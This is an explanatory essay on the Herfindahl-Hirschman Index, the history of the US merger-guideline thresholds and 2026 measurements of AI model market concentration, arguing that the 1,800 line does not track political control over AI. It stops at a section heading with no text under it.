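# Why antitrust concentration thresholds miss political control over AI

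## The concentration index, the 1,800 line and political control

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures market concentration on a scale from near 0 to 10,000, rising as fewer and larger firms account for a market's sales. The two US agencies that review mergers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, use it to identify the deals most likely to harm competition. Under their current merger guidelines, released in December 2023, a market is highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800.

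The index also seems useful outside merger review, as a way to judge whether one company or government could use artificial intelligence (AI) to gain or keep political power. The risk looks low if several firms of similar size sell AI, and high if one firm sells nearly all of it. Whether that inference holds depends on what the index counts and what it leaves out.

### How the index works

The HHI is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. Five equal firms hold 20% each, so their HHI is 5 × 20², or 2,000. Six equal firms hold 16.67% each, which gives 1,667. Both examples come from the Department of Justice's *Applying the Merger Guidelines*, the part of the guidelines that contains the concentration test. A monopoly has the maximum HHI of 10,000. For equal firms, the HHI is 10,000 divided by the number of firms, so the 1,800 line falls between five and six firms, at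 about 5.6.

Firms are rarely equal in size, and squaring their market shares gives the larger ones extra weight. Suppose one of six firms has half the sales and the other five have 10% each. The leader contributes 2,500 points and the others 100 apiece, for a total of 3,000. That is nearly twice the figure for six equal firms.

Squaring market shares also gives small firms very little weight in the index. A firm with 30% of sales adds 900 points, while a firm with 1% adds one. This suits a regulator who wants to know whether a few large sellers could raise prices, and it means that missing data on the smallest firms barely changes the total. But because the index depends only on market shares, a company with 1% of sales adds one point whether its product is interchangeable with its rivals' or does something no rival's product can do.

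A merger between firms with market shares of a and b percent raises the index by 2ab, because their contribution goes from a² + b² to (a + b)², which is a² + 2ab + b². For example, firms with 10% and 6% contribute 100 + 36 = 136 points while separate and 16² = 256 points once combined, a rise of 2 × 10 × 6 = 120. Calculating the rise requires only the merging firms' shares, but calculating the level of the index also requires the shares of the other firms.

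### What the 2023 guidelines presume

The main US merger statute, Section 7 of the Clayton Act, prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The guidelines connect the index to that prohibition through what lawyers call the structural presumption. The agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if either of these conditions holds:

- the index after the merger is above 1,800, and the merger raises it by more than 100 points;
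- the merged firm's share is above 30%, and the merger raises the index by more than 100 points.

Some invented mergers show how the conditions interact.

| Shares of the merging firms | Index after the merger | Rise in the index | Merged firm's share | Does the presumption apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.67% and 16.67% (two of six equal firms) | 2,222 | 556 | 33.3% | Yes, on both conditions |
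| 10% and 6% | 1,900 | 120 | 16% | Yes, on the index |
| 10% and 6% | 1,700 | 120 | 16% | No |
| 10% and 5% | 2,500 | 100 | 15% | No, because the rise must exceed 100 |
| 28% and 4% (17 other firms have 4% each) | 1,296 | 224 | 32% | Yes, on the merged firm's share |
| 60% and 0.5% | at least 3,660 | 60 | 60.5% | No |

The bottom row matters most for AI. A dominant firm can buy a very small one without setting off the presumption, even if the target owns the one technique that could have unseated the buyer. This is because the index counts only the target's share of sales, which is half a percentage point. The agencies can still challenge such a deal on other grounds. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?*, the 2023 guidelines also cover deals that entrench a dominant position or remove a possible future competitor.

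Merging firms can also rebut a presumption with evidence, which must be stronger the further the deal lies above the thresholds. In December 2025, for example, the FTC sued to stop Henkel, which makes Loctite construction adhesives, from buying the rival brand Liquid Nails for $725 million. The FTC argued in its complaint that the deal was presumptively unlawful under case law and the 2023 guidelines. Even so, the case went through a seven-day trial before a federal judge in New York blocked the purchase in August 2026, as Cooley's *FTC Court Win Blocks Henkel’s Acquisition of Liquid Nails* (2026) recounts.

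One established defence is that the target would otherwise collapse. According to Mondaq's *Lessons From a Failing Firm*, the guidelines require a grave probability that the firm will fail, little or no prospect of rescuing it through bankruptcy, and no other available purchaser. The last condition is demanding. When Fairfield Medical Center, a money-losing Ohio hospital, agreed to sell itself to a local competitor, FTC staff pressed it to look for other buyers. Fairfield gave up the deal, searched more widely and found a hospital system with no hospital in the same county.

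### The index depends on the market someone draws

Market shares depend on the relevant market, which is the set of products and places within which antitrust lawyers count them. In the glue case, its boundary may have determined whether the presumption applied. The FTC counted adhesives that home centres and hardware stores sell. It left out distributors, which it conceded carry more brands but tend to serve professionals buying in bulk (Sheppard Mullin, *FTC's New Litigation Strategy Sticks*, 2026). The FTC claimed that the merged firm would have 80% of the market it had defined (Law360, *$725M Liquid Nails Deal Would Harm Market, FTC Tells Judge*). A firm with an 80% share adds 6,400 points to the index by itself, more than three times the 1,800 threshold.

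The FTC did not offer the court a wider market of all construction adhesives as an alternative. In *FTC Alleges Consumers Stuck on Loctite and Liquid Nails Brands*, the lawyers Sakkopoulos and Hale take this as a sign that the merger would not have raised concentration enough in the wider market to trigger the presumption. Nobody has published figures for that market to confirm their inference. If they are right, the same deal falls on different sides of the line depending on which adhesives the market includes. Defining the market is even harder for AI models, since consumers, programmers and armies use them for quite different things.

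### A screen for mergers

The presumption applies to mergers, not to concentrated markets in themselves. A market can have an index of 10,000 for decades without triggering it, as long as no firm in that market merges, and a firm that grows from 20% to 70% by outselling its rivals is not subject to it. Monopolisation falls under a separate law, the Sherman Act, which requires the government to prove much more than a high share.

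Some important deals also fall outside the screen because they do not look like mergers. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes the "acqui-hire", in which a large technology company recruits a smaller firm's founders and research team and takes a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property. No voting shares or productive assets change hands, so the companies often do not have to notify the agencies. Microsoft hired almost all the employees of the AI company Inflection in this way, including its chief executive. British regulators reviewed and cleared the arrangement. US enforcers have not yet acted against any acqui-hire, although the FTC's chairman has argued that such deals should face review before they close.

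Antitrust has other tools besides its concentration thresholds. The agencies may count significant competitors instead of computing the HHI when shares are hard to measure. Courts have also accepted cases without high shares. Jones Day's *Innovation Effects Are Front And Center* (2026) describes one about heart valves. Edwards Lifesciences had already bought one of the two firms that, according to the FTC, were running US clinical trials of a new device for leaking valves, and it then tried to buy the other. Nobody had yet sold such a device, so there were no market shares to measure. In January 2026 a federal court stopped the second purchase anyway, relying on internal documents and testimony that the two programmes were competing on speed, valve sizes and trial results. A regulator who examined AI laboratories in the same way would look at the capabilities they were about to develop, which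 are closer to the question of political control than any share of revenue.

### Whether the line still holds

Many lawyers expected the Trump administration to scrap the Biden administration's 2023 guidelines. On 18 February 2025, however, the FTC's chairman, Ferguson, and the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division each told their staff to keep applying them. In his memorandum, *Merger Guidelines*, Ferguson (2025) argued that businesses could not plan around rules that were "one election away from rescission" and that the 2023 text largely restated earlier versions. WilmerHale notes that the antitrust division relied on the concentration thresholds in its first merger challenge under the new administration. Both memoranda left room for later revision.

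The agencies have not used that room, and the guidelines remain in force in December 2026. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide last updated in July, describes them as still shaping merger review. On 13 November the FTC (2026) announced a suit to stop Covetrus, a supplier of veterinary products, from buying its rival MWI. According to Townhall's *FTC Sues to Block $3.5 Billion Merger* (2026), the complaint again relies on the presumption, alleging that the deal would produce highly concentrated markets and is therefore presumptively unlawful under the guidelines. The agency applies the same framework to AI. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reports FTC lawyer Michael Franchak's view that the guidelines help the agency judge AI mergers in a volatile field.

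The guidelines do not bind courts, and the judge in the heart-valve case treated them as persuasive authority. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reported in late November that the top post in the Justice Department's antitrust division had been unfilled since June, with a nominee waiting for a Senate vote. A new head could reconsider the guidelines.

### Political control and decisive leads

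The test in merger law is whether a deal may lessen competition, and the law does not define political control. Here it means the ability to make decisions that bind others, or to escape the checks on those who make such decisions. With AI, someone could gain political control by deciding who may use an AI capability and for what.

The board of a homeowners' association has a modest form of political control. If it raises the annual dues, owners who opposed the increase must pay it too. If the board's secretary keeps the only list of owners' addresses and refuses to share it, owners who want to vote the board out can no longer reach one another to call a meeting, so the board escapes that check. Ownership shares don't measure any of this. If 400 households own one house each, the HHI for house ownership is 25 whether or not the secretary shares the list.

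A decisive capability lead is large and lasting enough to let its holder do something consequential that no one else can match or stop in time. In a hypothetical mountain town, six contractors split the road work equally, so the concentration index is 1,667, below the 1,800 line. Only one of them owns a machine that can clear the pass after an avalanche. A second machine would take three weeks to arrive, and the town's pharmacy has one week's supply of insulin. While the pass is shut, that contractor can demand nearly anything. If the pharmacy kept two months' supply, the contractor could charge a good price for clearing the pass but demand little else. Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends partly on how long others can wait.

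Four questions bring these ideas to bear on a real case:

1. Where does the index stand, and for which market?
2. Who can withhold the capability, by refusing it or cutting it off from people who need it, and who can command it, by ordering how it is used no matter who owns it?
3. How long would others need to match or replace it? This is the time to substitute.
4. Who can overrule the holder?

In the mountain town, the concentration index is below 1,800, but the contractor can still withhold the machine, and finding a substitute takes three weeks. A judge could overrule the contractor, but this would help only if the judge acted within the week. If the county has emergency powers, it can command the machine without owning it or having any market share. Someone must then be able to overrule the county too.

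The same valley has only one piano tuner, so the concentration index for piano tuning is 10,000, and a replacement might take a year to train. An economist would be right to expect high prices. But the tuner cannot impose decisions on anyone or disable any check on those who do, because nobody's safety or vote depends on a piano.

These two invented cases show only that the index can fail to track political control. The thesis to test is that it does fail to in AI, where a firm can have a decisive lead in a market with a moderate index, and a high index can be politically harmless. Evidence could count against this thesis in at least two ways. Leads in capability might turn into sales so quickly that the index reflects them in time to be useful. Or large firms in concentrated industries might turn their size into political influence so regularly that a high index is a warning sign in any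 market, including piano tuning.

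## How the 1,800 line was set and which harms it targets

The Department of Justice introduced the 1,800 line in 1982. The antitrust agencies raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. Whether the 1,800 line can serve as a warning about political control depends partly on why officials chose it and which harm they wanted to prevent.

### The lines from 1968 to 2023

The first guidelines, the U.S. Department of Justice's *1968 Merger Guidelines*, measured concentration by the combined share of the four largest firms, not by the HHI. A market was highly concentrated if those firms held about 75% of sales or more. In such a market, the Department would ordinarily challenge a merger between two firms with 4% each, or the purchase of a firm with 1% by a firm with 15%. Those deals raise the HHI by only 32 and 30 points. The Department said it was concerned that a few large sellers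 would compete less vigorously on price and spend too much on inefficient production or promotion.

In 1968 the Department also allowed exceptions that would matter for AI. It might depart from its share tables where new technology was creating or transforming an industry, because current market boundaries and shares might then mean little. It also expected to challenge some purchases of very small firms whose market share could understate their importance, such as a newcomer with a patent on a much better product.

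The U.S. Department of Justice adopted the HHI in its *1982 Merger Guidelines*. The guidelines classified a market as unconcentrated below an HHI of 1,000, moderately concentrated from 1,000 to 1,800, and highly concentrated above 1,800. The Department explained that the two lines corresponded roughly to combined market shares of 50% and 70% for the four largest firms, based on its own study of how firms' sizes vary within markets. It cited no comparable study of prices.

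The line is imprecise even as a translation of the older measure. Suppose four firms hold 70% of a market and ten others have 3% each. If the four are equal, the index is 1,315, well below the line. If one has 40% and the other three have 10% each, the index is 1,990. The Department cautioned that its numerical divisions implied "greater precision than is possible" with the tools of the time, and that cases just above and just below a line raised similar concerns.

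Ten years later the Department and the FTC issued guidelines together for the first time, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Issue Horizontal Merger Guidelines* (1992) announced. They kept the 1982 lines. The main changes since 1968 look like this:

| Guidelines | When was a market highly concentrated? | Which mergers in such a market faced a likely challenge or a presumption of harm? |
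|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Four largest firms hold about 75% or more | Two firms with 4% each, or 15% buying 1% |
| 1982 and 1992 | HHI above 1,800 | Those raising the index by about 100 or more |
| 2010 | HHI above 2,500 | Those raising the index by more than 200 |
| 2023 | HHI above 1,800 | Those raising the index by more than 100 |

Under the 2010 lines, a merger between two of five equal firms triggered the presumption, but a merger between two of six did not. Under the 2023 lines, even a merger between two of seven equal firms triggers it, because the merger raises the index by 408 points to 1,837.

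Nocke and Whinston (2022), in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, found that the agencies had never clearly explained the theory or evidence behind the 1968 and 1982 thresholds. The agencies said they raised the thresholds in 2010 to match the mergers they actually challenged. This made the guidelines reflect enforcement more accurately, but it was not an economic argument for a threshold of 2,500.

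In practice the line has not separated the mergers that the agencies fight from those they allow. An online appendix by Nocke and Whinston covers mergers that the FTC investigated in depth between 1996 and 2011, and the 1,800 line was in force for nearly all of that period. The FTC tried to block or modify 40% of the 140 deals that would have left the index below 1,800. It also cleared many deals above the line without conditions.

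### Where the 30% rule comes from

The 30% market share in the other presumption of the 2023 guidelines comes from a 1963 Supreme Court decision that stopped Philadelphia National Bank from merging with a local rival, Girard. The two banks had roughly 20% and 15% of the area's commercial banking. The Court did not try to identify the smallest share that would threaten competition, but said it was "clear that 30% presents that threat". Economists and lawyers whom the Court cited had proposed triggers of 20% and 25%. The Court did not decide whether those tests were valid, and noted only that the merged bank's share would exceed all of them.

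The 30% figure therefore describes one merger that seemed clearly too large. The 2023 guidelines also require that the merger raise the index by more than 100 points, a condition that does not come from the case. The Philadelphia merger would have raised the index by about 600 points and increased the combined share of the area's two largest banks from 44% to 59%. Today the rule also covers a firm with a 30% share that buys a firm with 2%, which raises the index by 120 points. If the market's other leading firm also has 30%, the combined share of the top two rises only from 60% to 62%.

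The 1982 guidelines had a separate rule for dominant firms that was stricter in one respect than the 2023 presumption. The Department was likely to challenge any merger between a firm with at least 1% of the market and a leader with at least 35%, provided the leader was about twice as large as its nearest rival. A leader with 40% could therefore face a challenge for buying a firm with 1%. The agencies dropped this rule in 1992, and the 2023 presumption would not cover that purchase, because it raises the index by only 80 points.

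### Why economists link the index to price

The best-known link between the index and prices comes from the Cournot model, in which firms sell an identical product and each decides how much to make. Price depends on total output, so a firm that makes one more unit slightly lowers the price of everything it already sells.

Let firm i make qᵢ units out of a total of Q, at a price of P, and let each extra unit cost the firm cᵢ. Let d be the amount by which one more unit lowers the price. The firm earns P from an extra unit but loses d on each of its qᵢ existing units. It will expand until the net gain equals the cost of the unit:

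P − qᵢd = cᵢ, or P − cᵢ = qᵢd

The left side of the second equation is the firm's markup. Dividing by P gives the markup as a fraction of the price. The firm's market share sᵢ is qᵢ/Q, so qᵢ can be written as sᵢQ:

(P − cᵢ)/P = sᵢ × (Qd/P)

The term in brackets is the inverse of the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Each firm's markup is therefore its market share divided by the elasticity, sᵢ/ε. To find the average markup for the market, weight each firm's markup by its share and add them up. This gives the sum of the squared shares divided by the elasticity:

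average markup = H/ε

Here H is the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1, so 1,800 becomes 0.18. Nocke and Whinston credit the result to a 1976 paper by Cowling and Waterson.

In a market where one firm has half the sales and five firms have 10% each, H is 0.30. If the elasticity is 1.5, the leader's markup is 0.5/1.5, or 33.3% of the price, and each small firm's is 0.1/1.5, or 6.7%. At a price of $90, an extra unit costs the leader $60 and each small firm $84. The average markup, weighted by share, is 0.30/1.5, or 20%.

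The formula gives a regulator who cares about prices a reason to square market shares, but no reason to draw the line at 1,800. At that level the average markup is 18% if the elasticity is 1, 12% if it is 1.5 and 7.2% if it is 2.5. Each additional point on the index raises the markup by the same amount, so harm does not suddenly begin at any level. To base the line on consumer harm, the Department would have needed to choose a tolerable markup and a typical elasticity, and in 1982 it published neither.

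Prices can even fall as the index rises. Suppose two identical firms make a product at a cost of $40 a unit, and the price is $100 minus the number of units they make together. In the Cournot model, each firm makes 20 units, the price is $60 and the index is 5,000. Now one firm cuts its cost to $10 a unit. It expands to 40 units, and its rival shrinks to 10. The price falls to $50, while the index rises to 6,800. Customers are better off, although they depend more on one supplier. The index reflects that dependence, but a regulator concerned with price would be right not to object to it.

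Price also determines how the agencies draw markets. In 1982 the Department introduced the hypothetical monopolist test, in which officials imagine a single firm that sells every product in a group and ask whether it could profitably raise the price by about 5%. If too many buyers would switch to something else within a year, the group is too narrow and officials add products. The Department also counted factories that could easily start making the product within six months.

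The test thus accounts for how long substitution takes, but its time limit is suited to overcharging. A customer who pays 5% too much for eleven months loses some money, but a town with a week's supply of insulin cannot wait eleven months for another way to clear the road. Officials could correctly place two suppliers in the same market under merger law even though neither could replace the other in time to prevent this kind of harm.

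### The argument from collusion

The markup formula assumes that each firm acts alone. In 1982 the Department's larger concern was that firms might coordinate their prices, with or without an explicit agreement. The Department reasoned that the more firms it takes to control a given share of the supply, the harder it is for them to reach and enforce a consensus. It preferred the HHI to the four-firm share partly because the index gives extra weight to large firms, which probably matter most in any collusion. According to Nocke and Whinston, the economists Carlton and Peltzman trace the choice to William Baxter, who headed the antitrust division and admired a 1964 theory by George Stigler that related successful collusion to the HHI.

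Collusion is easier to sustain with fewer firms. In a simple example, six equal firms keep the price high and share a profit of $60 million a month, or $10 million each. A firm that secretly undercuts the others can take nearly the whole $60 million for one month, but a price war then eliminates all later profits. Under these assumptions, collusion lasts only if each firm values next month's profit at least 83% as much as this month's. With two firms, each earns $30 million by cooperating, so the minimum falls to 50%.

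Mergers between unequal firms are harder to assess, because the firm with the most to gain from cheating can break up a cartel. In *The structural presumption in the 2023 US Merger Guidelines*, the economic consultants Wohlleben and Bernardini (2025) simulated how mergers change these incentives and found that most mergers in their model made coordination less likely. The merged firm had more reason to cooperate, but the other firms had less, because the merger had softened competition and a price war would now cost them less. Coordination became more likely mainly when two small firms merged, which raises the index very little. Wohlleben and Bernardini consider the index a poor proxy for the risk of collusion because it rises as firms become more unequal, whereas collusion is often easier among equals.

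Nocke and Whinston concede that economists have not settled how firms coordinate without an agreement and that their own results depend on one model. They also cite evidence that mergers can lead to coordination in practice, from a study by Miller and Weinberg, who found signs of it among large US brewers after regulators allowed Miller and Coors to combine their American operations in 2008.

### The change in the index and its level

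Almost every merger between competitors would raise prices at least a little if it didn't lower the firms' costs, so a merger screen has to allow for cost savings. Nocke and Whinston therefore calculated how much a merger must reduce the merging firms' costs to leave consumers no worse off.

When two equal firms merge in the Cournot model, the cost reduction needed to keep the price from rising depends only on the elasticity, ε, and the change in the index. If each firm has a share s, the reduction is s/(ε − s). With an elasticity of 1.5, two firms with 10% each must cut their costs by 0.1/1.4, or about 7%. This is true whether one rival holds the other 80% of the market, which makes the index after the merger 6,800, or eighty firms hold 1% each, which makes it 480. The rivals' shares don't matter because a merger that leaves the price unchanged gives rivals no reason to change their output.

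To test whether this held outside a simple model, Nocke and Whinston used Miller and Weinberg's estimates of how American beer drinkers respond to prices. They simulated all 390 possible mergers between two of five brewers in 39 local markets. In one version of the model, each extra 100 points that a merger added to the index raised the required cost saving by 3.15 percentage points. An extra 1,000 points in the index's level raised it by only 0.35 points, which was not statistically significant. If mergers typically cut costs by 3%, the best simple rule was to block those that raised the index by more than a threshold of between 113 and 181 points, whatever its level.

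The simulations cover only one industry and assume that the brewers do not coordinate. In more flexible versions of the statistical analysis, the level of the index had some effect, mostly in very concentrated markets, so Nocke and Whinston do not rule out that it matters. But given their findings, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that crossing 1,800 matters in itself, even for prices.

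### Testing the line against prices

The most direct test of a threshold is a merger retrospective, in which economists compare prices before and after a past merger with prices in places the merger did not affect. Hosken and colleagues studied 14 areas with grocery mergers and found price increases most often where markets were already highly concentrated, which gives some support to using the level of the index. Garmon examined 28 hospital mergers, and Kwoka drew on retrospectives of nine mergers to argue that regulators had been too lenient towards deals below the thresholds.

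These studies show that concentration can help predict higher prices, but they are too small to establish whether the line belongs at 1,500, 1,800 or 2,500. A few dozen mergers in hospitals and supermarkets also provide little evidence about industries with different customers, costs and barriers to entry.

Because they had few merger retrospectives to use, Wohlleben and Bernardini tested the thresholds on 30,000 invented markets, each with four to nine firms. In each market, they merged two firms chosen at random, allowed the merger to cut the firms' costs by up to 5%, and calculated the effect on prices. They counted a false positive when the thresholds flagged a merger that lowered prices, and a false negative when the thresholds missed a merger that raised prices by at least 2%.

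| Screen | Beneficial mergers wrongly flagged | Harmful mergers missed | All mergers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 thresholds | 14.5% | 2.7% | 38.5% |
| 2023 thresholds | 53.1% | 0.03% | 77.7% |
| Any rise in the index above 200 | 32.8% | 0% | 58.2% |

The 2023 thresholds caught almost every harmful merger, but they also flagged more than half of the beneficial ones. A rule that ignored the level of the index did better on both counts, and it also beat the 2023 thresholds when Wohlleben and Bernardini reran the test with Cournot competition. The exact percentages deserve less weight than the ranking, because no market in the simulation had more than nine firms, and regulators see many deals in less concentrated industries. Flagging a merger only leads regulators to look more closely, so a false positive causes delays and legal fees, while a harmful merger that regulators miss may raise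 prices for years.

The agencies wrote in 2023 that the lower line better reflected the law and the risk to competition. Wohlleben and Bernardini point out that the agencies cited many court decisions for the legal claim but no evidence for the economic one. Other critics had made the same complaint in 2024, and added that existing studies of past mergers were not precise enough to justify the move from 2,500 to 1,800. These critics also doubted that the move would change much, since the agencies rarely go to court near the line. In the cases the agencies litigated, the average index after the merger was 6,535 between 2000 and 2010 and 5,805 in the following decade.

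Defenders of the change have some evidence. Susan Athey and David Lawrence, who helped to write the 2023 guidelines, published a survey of research that connects concentration with harm. In December 2024 the federal judge who stopped the supermarket chain Kroger from buying its rival Albertsons declined to return to the 2010 thresholds, although the companies' economist had called the new ones unreasonably low. But a general connection between concentration and harm is consistent with many possible thresholds. The choice of 1,800 is best understood as a judgement about how cautious to be, using a number that officials already had.

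### The political fears of 1950

The Celler–Kefauver Act of 1950 gave the merger law its modern form by strengthening Section 7 of the Clayton Act. Several members of Congress worried that mergers would raise prices, but some of the law's leading supporters also feared for democracy. Senator Estes Kefauver argued that people who lost control over their economic welfare would lose the means to direct their political future. He predicted that the public would eventually take over industries that had become too concentrated, leading either to fascism or to state ownership followed by socialism or communism. In the House debate, Representative Emanuel Celler read from a report claiming that industrial monopolies had brought Hitler to power.

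Celler's passage described industrialists installing a dictator, whereas Kefauver expected a reaction against industrialists that would hand their power to the state. In both cases the danger came from the combined size of the largest companies as well as from their position in any one market. The HHI does not measure combined size. A company with 10% of the sales in each of fifty industries would be enormous, yet it would add only 100 points to each industry's index.

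For a time the courts gave these concerns some weight. In 1962 the Supreme Court stopped the Brown Shoe company from buying a rival, noting that Congress had feared the effect of concentration on non-economic values. It also accepted that preserving an industry of small firms might occasionally mean higher prices. Four years later, in the Von's Grocery case, the Court ruled against a merger between two Los Angeles grocery chains with 4.7% and 4.2% of the market, which raised the index by about 39 points, to roughly 300. Justice Potter Stewart complained in his dissent that the only consistent feature of such cases was that "the Government always wins".

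### Bork, Pitofsky and the problem of weighing politics

Robert Bork, a law professor and later a federal judge, attacked this approach in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He argued that antitrust should have one goal, which he called consumer welfare. The term was slightly misleading, because Bork counted a cost saving as a gain even if the merged firm kept all of it instead of lowering prices. His main point was that judges cannot apply a law with conflicting goals. If a merger would make shoes cheaper but drive small shoemakers out of business, a judge has no common unit for comparing the two effects.

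A year later Robert Pitofsky, who went on to chair the FTC, replied in *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979). He argued that excluding political values was bad history as well as bad policy, since Congress had plainly cared about them. The concerns he identified were that concentrated economic power would breed antidemocratic pressure, that a few private decision-makers would control everyone else's welfare, and that an economy dominated by giant firms would force the government to intervene more heavily. He still wanted economic considerations to be paramount, but not the only ones.

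Bork's side largely won. In 1979 the Supreme Court cited his book when it described the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription". In its 1982 guidelines, the U.S. Department of Justice stated a single unifying theme, that mergers should not create or enhance market power. It defined market power as the ability to keep prices above competitive levels for a significant time, and the harm as a transfer of wealth from buyers to sellers and a waste of resources. The 1,800 line thus entered merger law in a document meant to prevent overcharging. In 1986 the Court ruled that a beef packer could not stop a merger between competitors merely because it feared tougher price competition from the merged firm.

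Some of the older language survives in the guidelines that Ferguson told his staff to keep applying, which begin with a 1958 Supreme Court passage linking competition to the preservation of "our democratic political and social institutions". None of the eleven guidelines that follow includes a test of political effects. By the passage's reasoning, they may not need one, because competition is supposed to protect democracy as a by-product.

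Besides Bork's argument, those who want to keep politics out of merger law argue that the statute refers to competition and monopoly, that judges have no special ability to predict which mergers will weaken a democracy, and that companies need to know in advance which deals are lawful. The most serious objection is that a political test would give political power to whoever applies it. An administration could approve mergers for friendly companies, block them for hostile ones, and defend each decision as a judgement about democracy.

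This objection is strong against a test that officials apply case by case, but much weaker against a fixed rule. If Congress decided that concentration posed a political risk, it could lower the line for every industry, and no one would have to judge the politics of a particular deal. The lower line would stop some mergers that would have reduced prices, and legislators could decide how much of that loss to accept.

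But a lower line would still depend only on market shares. In the mountain town, a merger between any two of the six road contractors raises the index by 556 points, whether or not one of them owns the machine that can clear the pass.

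## The AI model market in July 2026, measured four ways

To calculate an HHI for AI models, a researcher must choose what to take shares of. Sales are the obvious choice, but the OECD notes that data on market shares are difficult to obtain. Researchers have therefore used whatever data they could find, and their HHI values in 2026 ranged from 360 to 5,539.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each stage of AI production and found it far higher in chips and minerals than in models. For models, the paper calculated the concentration index by use, by developer and by country. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked companies' market shares over three years as part of a study of prices. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, counted business relationships. The last column of the table shows 10,000 divided by each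 index, which is the number of equal-sized holders that would produce that index.

| Source | Unit of the shares | Period | Index | Equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akimitsu | Use on the platform OpenRouter, by company | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Akimitsu | Frontier models, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | about 20 |
| Akimitsu | Frontier models, by developer's country | 2026 to July, provisional | 5,539 | 1.8 |
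| Du | Market share, by company | First quarter of 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Cen and colleagues | Business relationships that concern AI models, by company | November 2022 to October 2026 | 360 | about 28 |

### Use on one platform

OpenRouter gives software developers access to models from many companies. On 20 July 2026, the largest company had 19% of the activity there, and every other company had less than 16%. Akimitsu's figure of 1,149 is a minimum because it sums the squared shares of only the companies that OpenRouter names.

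Anyone can repeat the calculation with later shares. For the week beginning 19 October, OpenRouter reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had 26.5% of requests. The next eight companies had 20.1%, 18.5%, 10.7%, 5.5%, 4.7%, 2.0%, 2.0% and 1.8%, and all the others together had 8.3%. The nine named shares give:

26.5² + 20.1² + 18.5² + 10.7² + 5.5² + 4.7² + 2.0² + 2.0² + 1.8² ≈ 1,627

If a single company held the whole of the remaining 8.3%, the index would be 69 points higher, so the missing term matters little.

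The index seems to have risen by nearly 500 points in three months. Part of the rise may come from a difference in units, since OpenRouter's market-share chart counts requests while its model rankings count tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. But use of the platform also shifts quickly. *China's cheap AI flood*, a report by the consultancy Sinolytics, describes a week in which total volume rose by roughly 150% after Tencent and Nvidia each offered a free version of a model.

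OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. According to its notes, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) excludes requests that customers send straight to a developer's own service. It therefore misses a bank's use of OpenAI models under a direct contract and a student's use of the ChatGPT app. OpenRouter's customers tend to be independent developers and cost-conscious start-ups, not large companies, according to Sinolytics. Such customers have a strong reason to choose cheap models. DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.28 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 costs $25. OpenRouter also doesn't always identify a model's developer. It listed the developer of Space Bunny Alpha, one of the three most-used models in the month to late October, only as "stealth".

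Measuring spending instead of tokens changes the result again. Vercel, a software company that runs a similar service, reported that in July Anthropic accounted for 65% of its customers' spending and 30% of their tokens. Anthropic alone therefore adds 4,225 points to a concentration index based on spending, compared with 900 points to one based on tokens. Vercel's customers may be no more typical than OpenRouter's, but both calculations cover the same customers in the same month.

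### Du's falling index

Du's index fell from 4,558 in the first quarter of 2023 to 2,086 in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the change came from OpenAI, whose share dropped from 65% to 34%. OpenAI's contribution to the index fell from 4,225 points to 1,156, while the combined contribution of all other companies rose from 333 to 930.

Du classes the latest figure as moderately concentrated because it falls below 2,500, the 2010 threshold for high concentration. The agencies had abandoned that threshold more than two years before the paper appeared. Under the current threshold, the market was highly concentrated in all five quarters for which Du gives a figure. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of concentration in blockchain records, reports its results under both the 2010 and current thresholds, and two of its figures fall into different categories depending on which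 set is used.

Du and Akimitsu thus place the market on opposite sides of 1,800 in figures only a few months apart. The market probably did not change that quickly, since Du's index took the whole previous year to fall by about 200 points. The two papers probably cover different customers, because the leading company has a 34% share in Du and 19% in Akimitsu. Du's description of the data gives sources for prices and model records but none for market shares, so a reader cannot tell whose purchases the shares cover or whether they measure money, tokens or users.

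The downward trend in Du's index is still plausible, though its exact level is less reliable. The OECD counts eight developers at the "economic frontier", which it defines by the quality and price of models, compared with two developers three years earlier. It adds that developers typically stay there for only a few months.

### Counting releases

Akimitsu's other figures are based on counts of frontier models, those near the leading edge when they appear, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index for 2025 is only about 490 when calculated by developer.

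A count of releases gives a minor model as much weight as the best model of the year. Suppose one developer released a single outstanding model among the 164 in the 2025 sample, and another released ten modest ones. The first would have 0.6% of the releases and add about 0.4 of a point to the index, while the second would have 6.1% and add 37 points.

Any count also depends on which models are included. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) relies on Epoch's list of notable models. The report notes that Epoch selects these by hand, for reasons such as technical advances, historical significance or high citation rates, so the list doesn't cover every model.

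Grouping the same releases by the developer's country gives a much higher index. It was 2,977 in 2023, according to Akimitsu, and the published counts for 2025 are enough to recalculate that year's value. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American organisations released 68:

10,000 × (79² + 68²) / 164² ≈ 4,040

The other 17 models add between 6 and 107 points, depending on how many countries they came from.

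Akimitsu's figure for 2026 is 5,539, but it is provisional because it rests on only 23 models. That value is possible only if one country released 16 of them, another released six and a third released one. If the leading country had released one model fewer and the runner-up one more, the index would have been 5,198. The opposite change would have made it 5,955. The larger 2025 sample is better evidence because moving one model between China and the United States changes its index by fewer than 20 points. That sample already puts the index at more than twice the 1,800 threshold.

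Concentration by country is also high when measured by activity instead of releases. In July, Chinese developers' models drew about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter and American developers' models about 33%. The squares of those two shares add up to 5,445. Akimitsu's figure of 1,149 is for the same platform and month, but with activity divided by company.

### Counting business relationships

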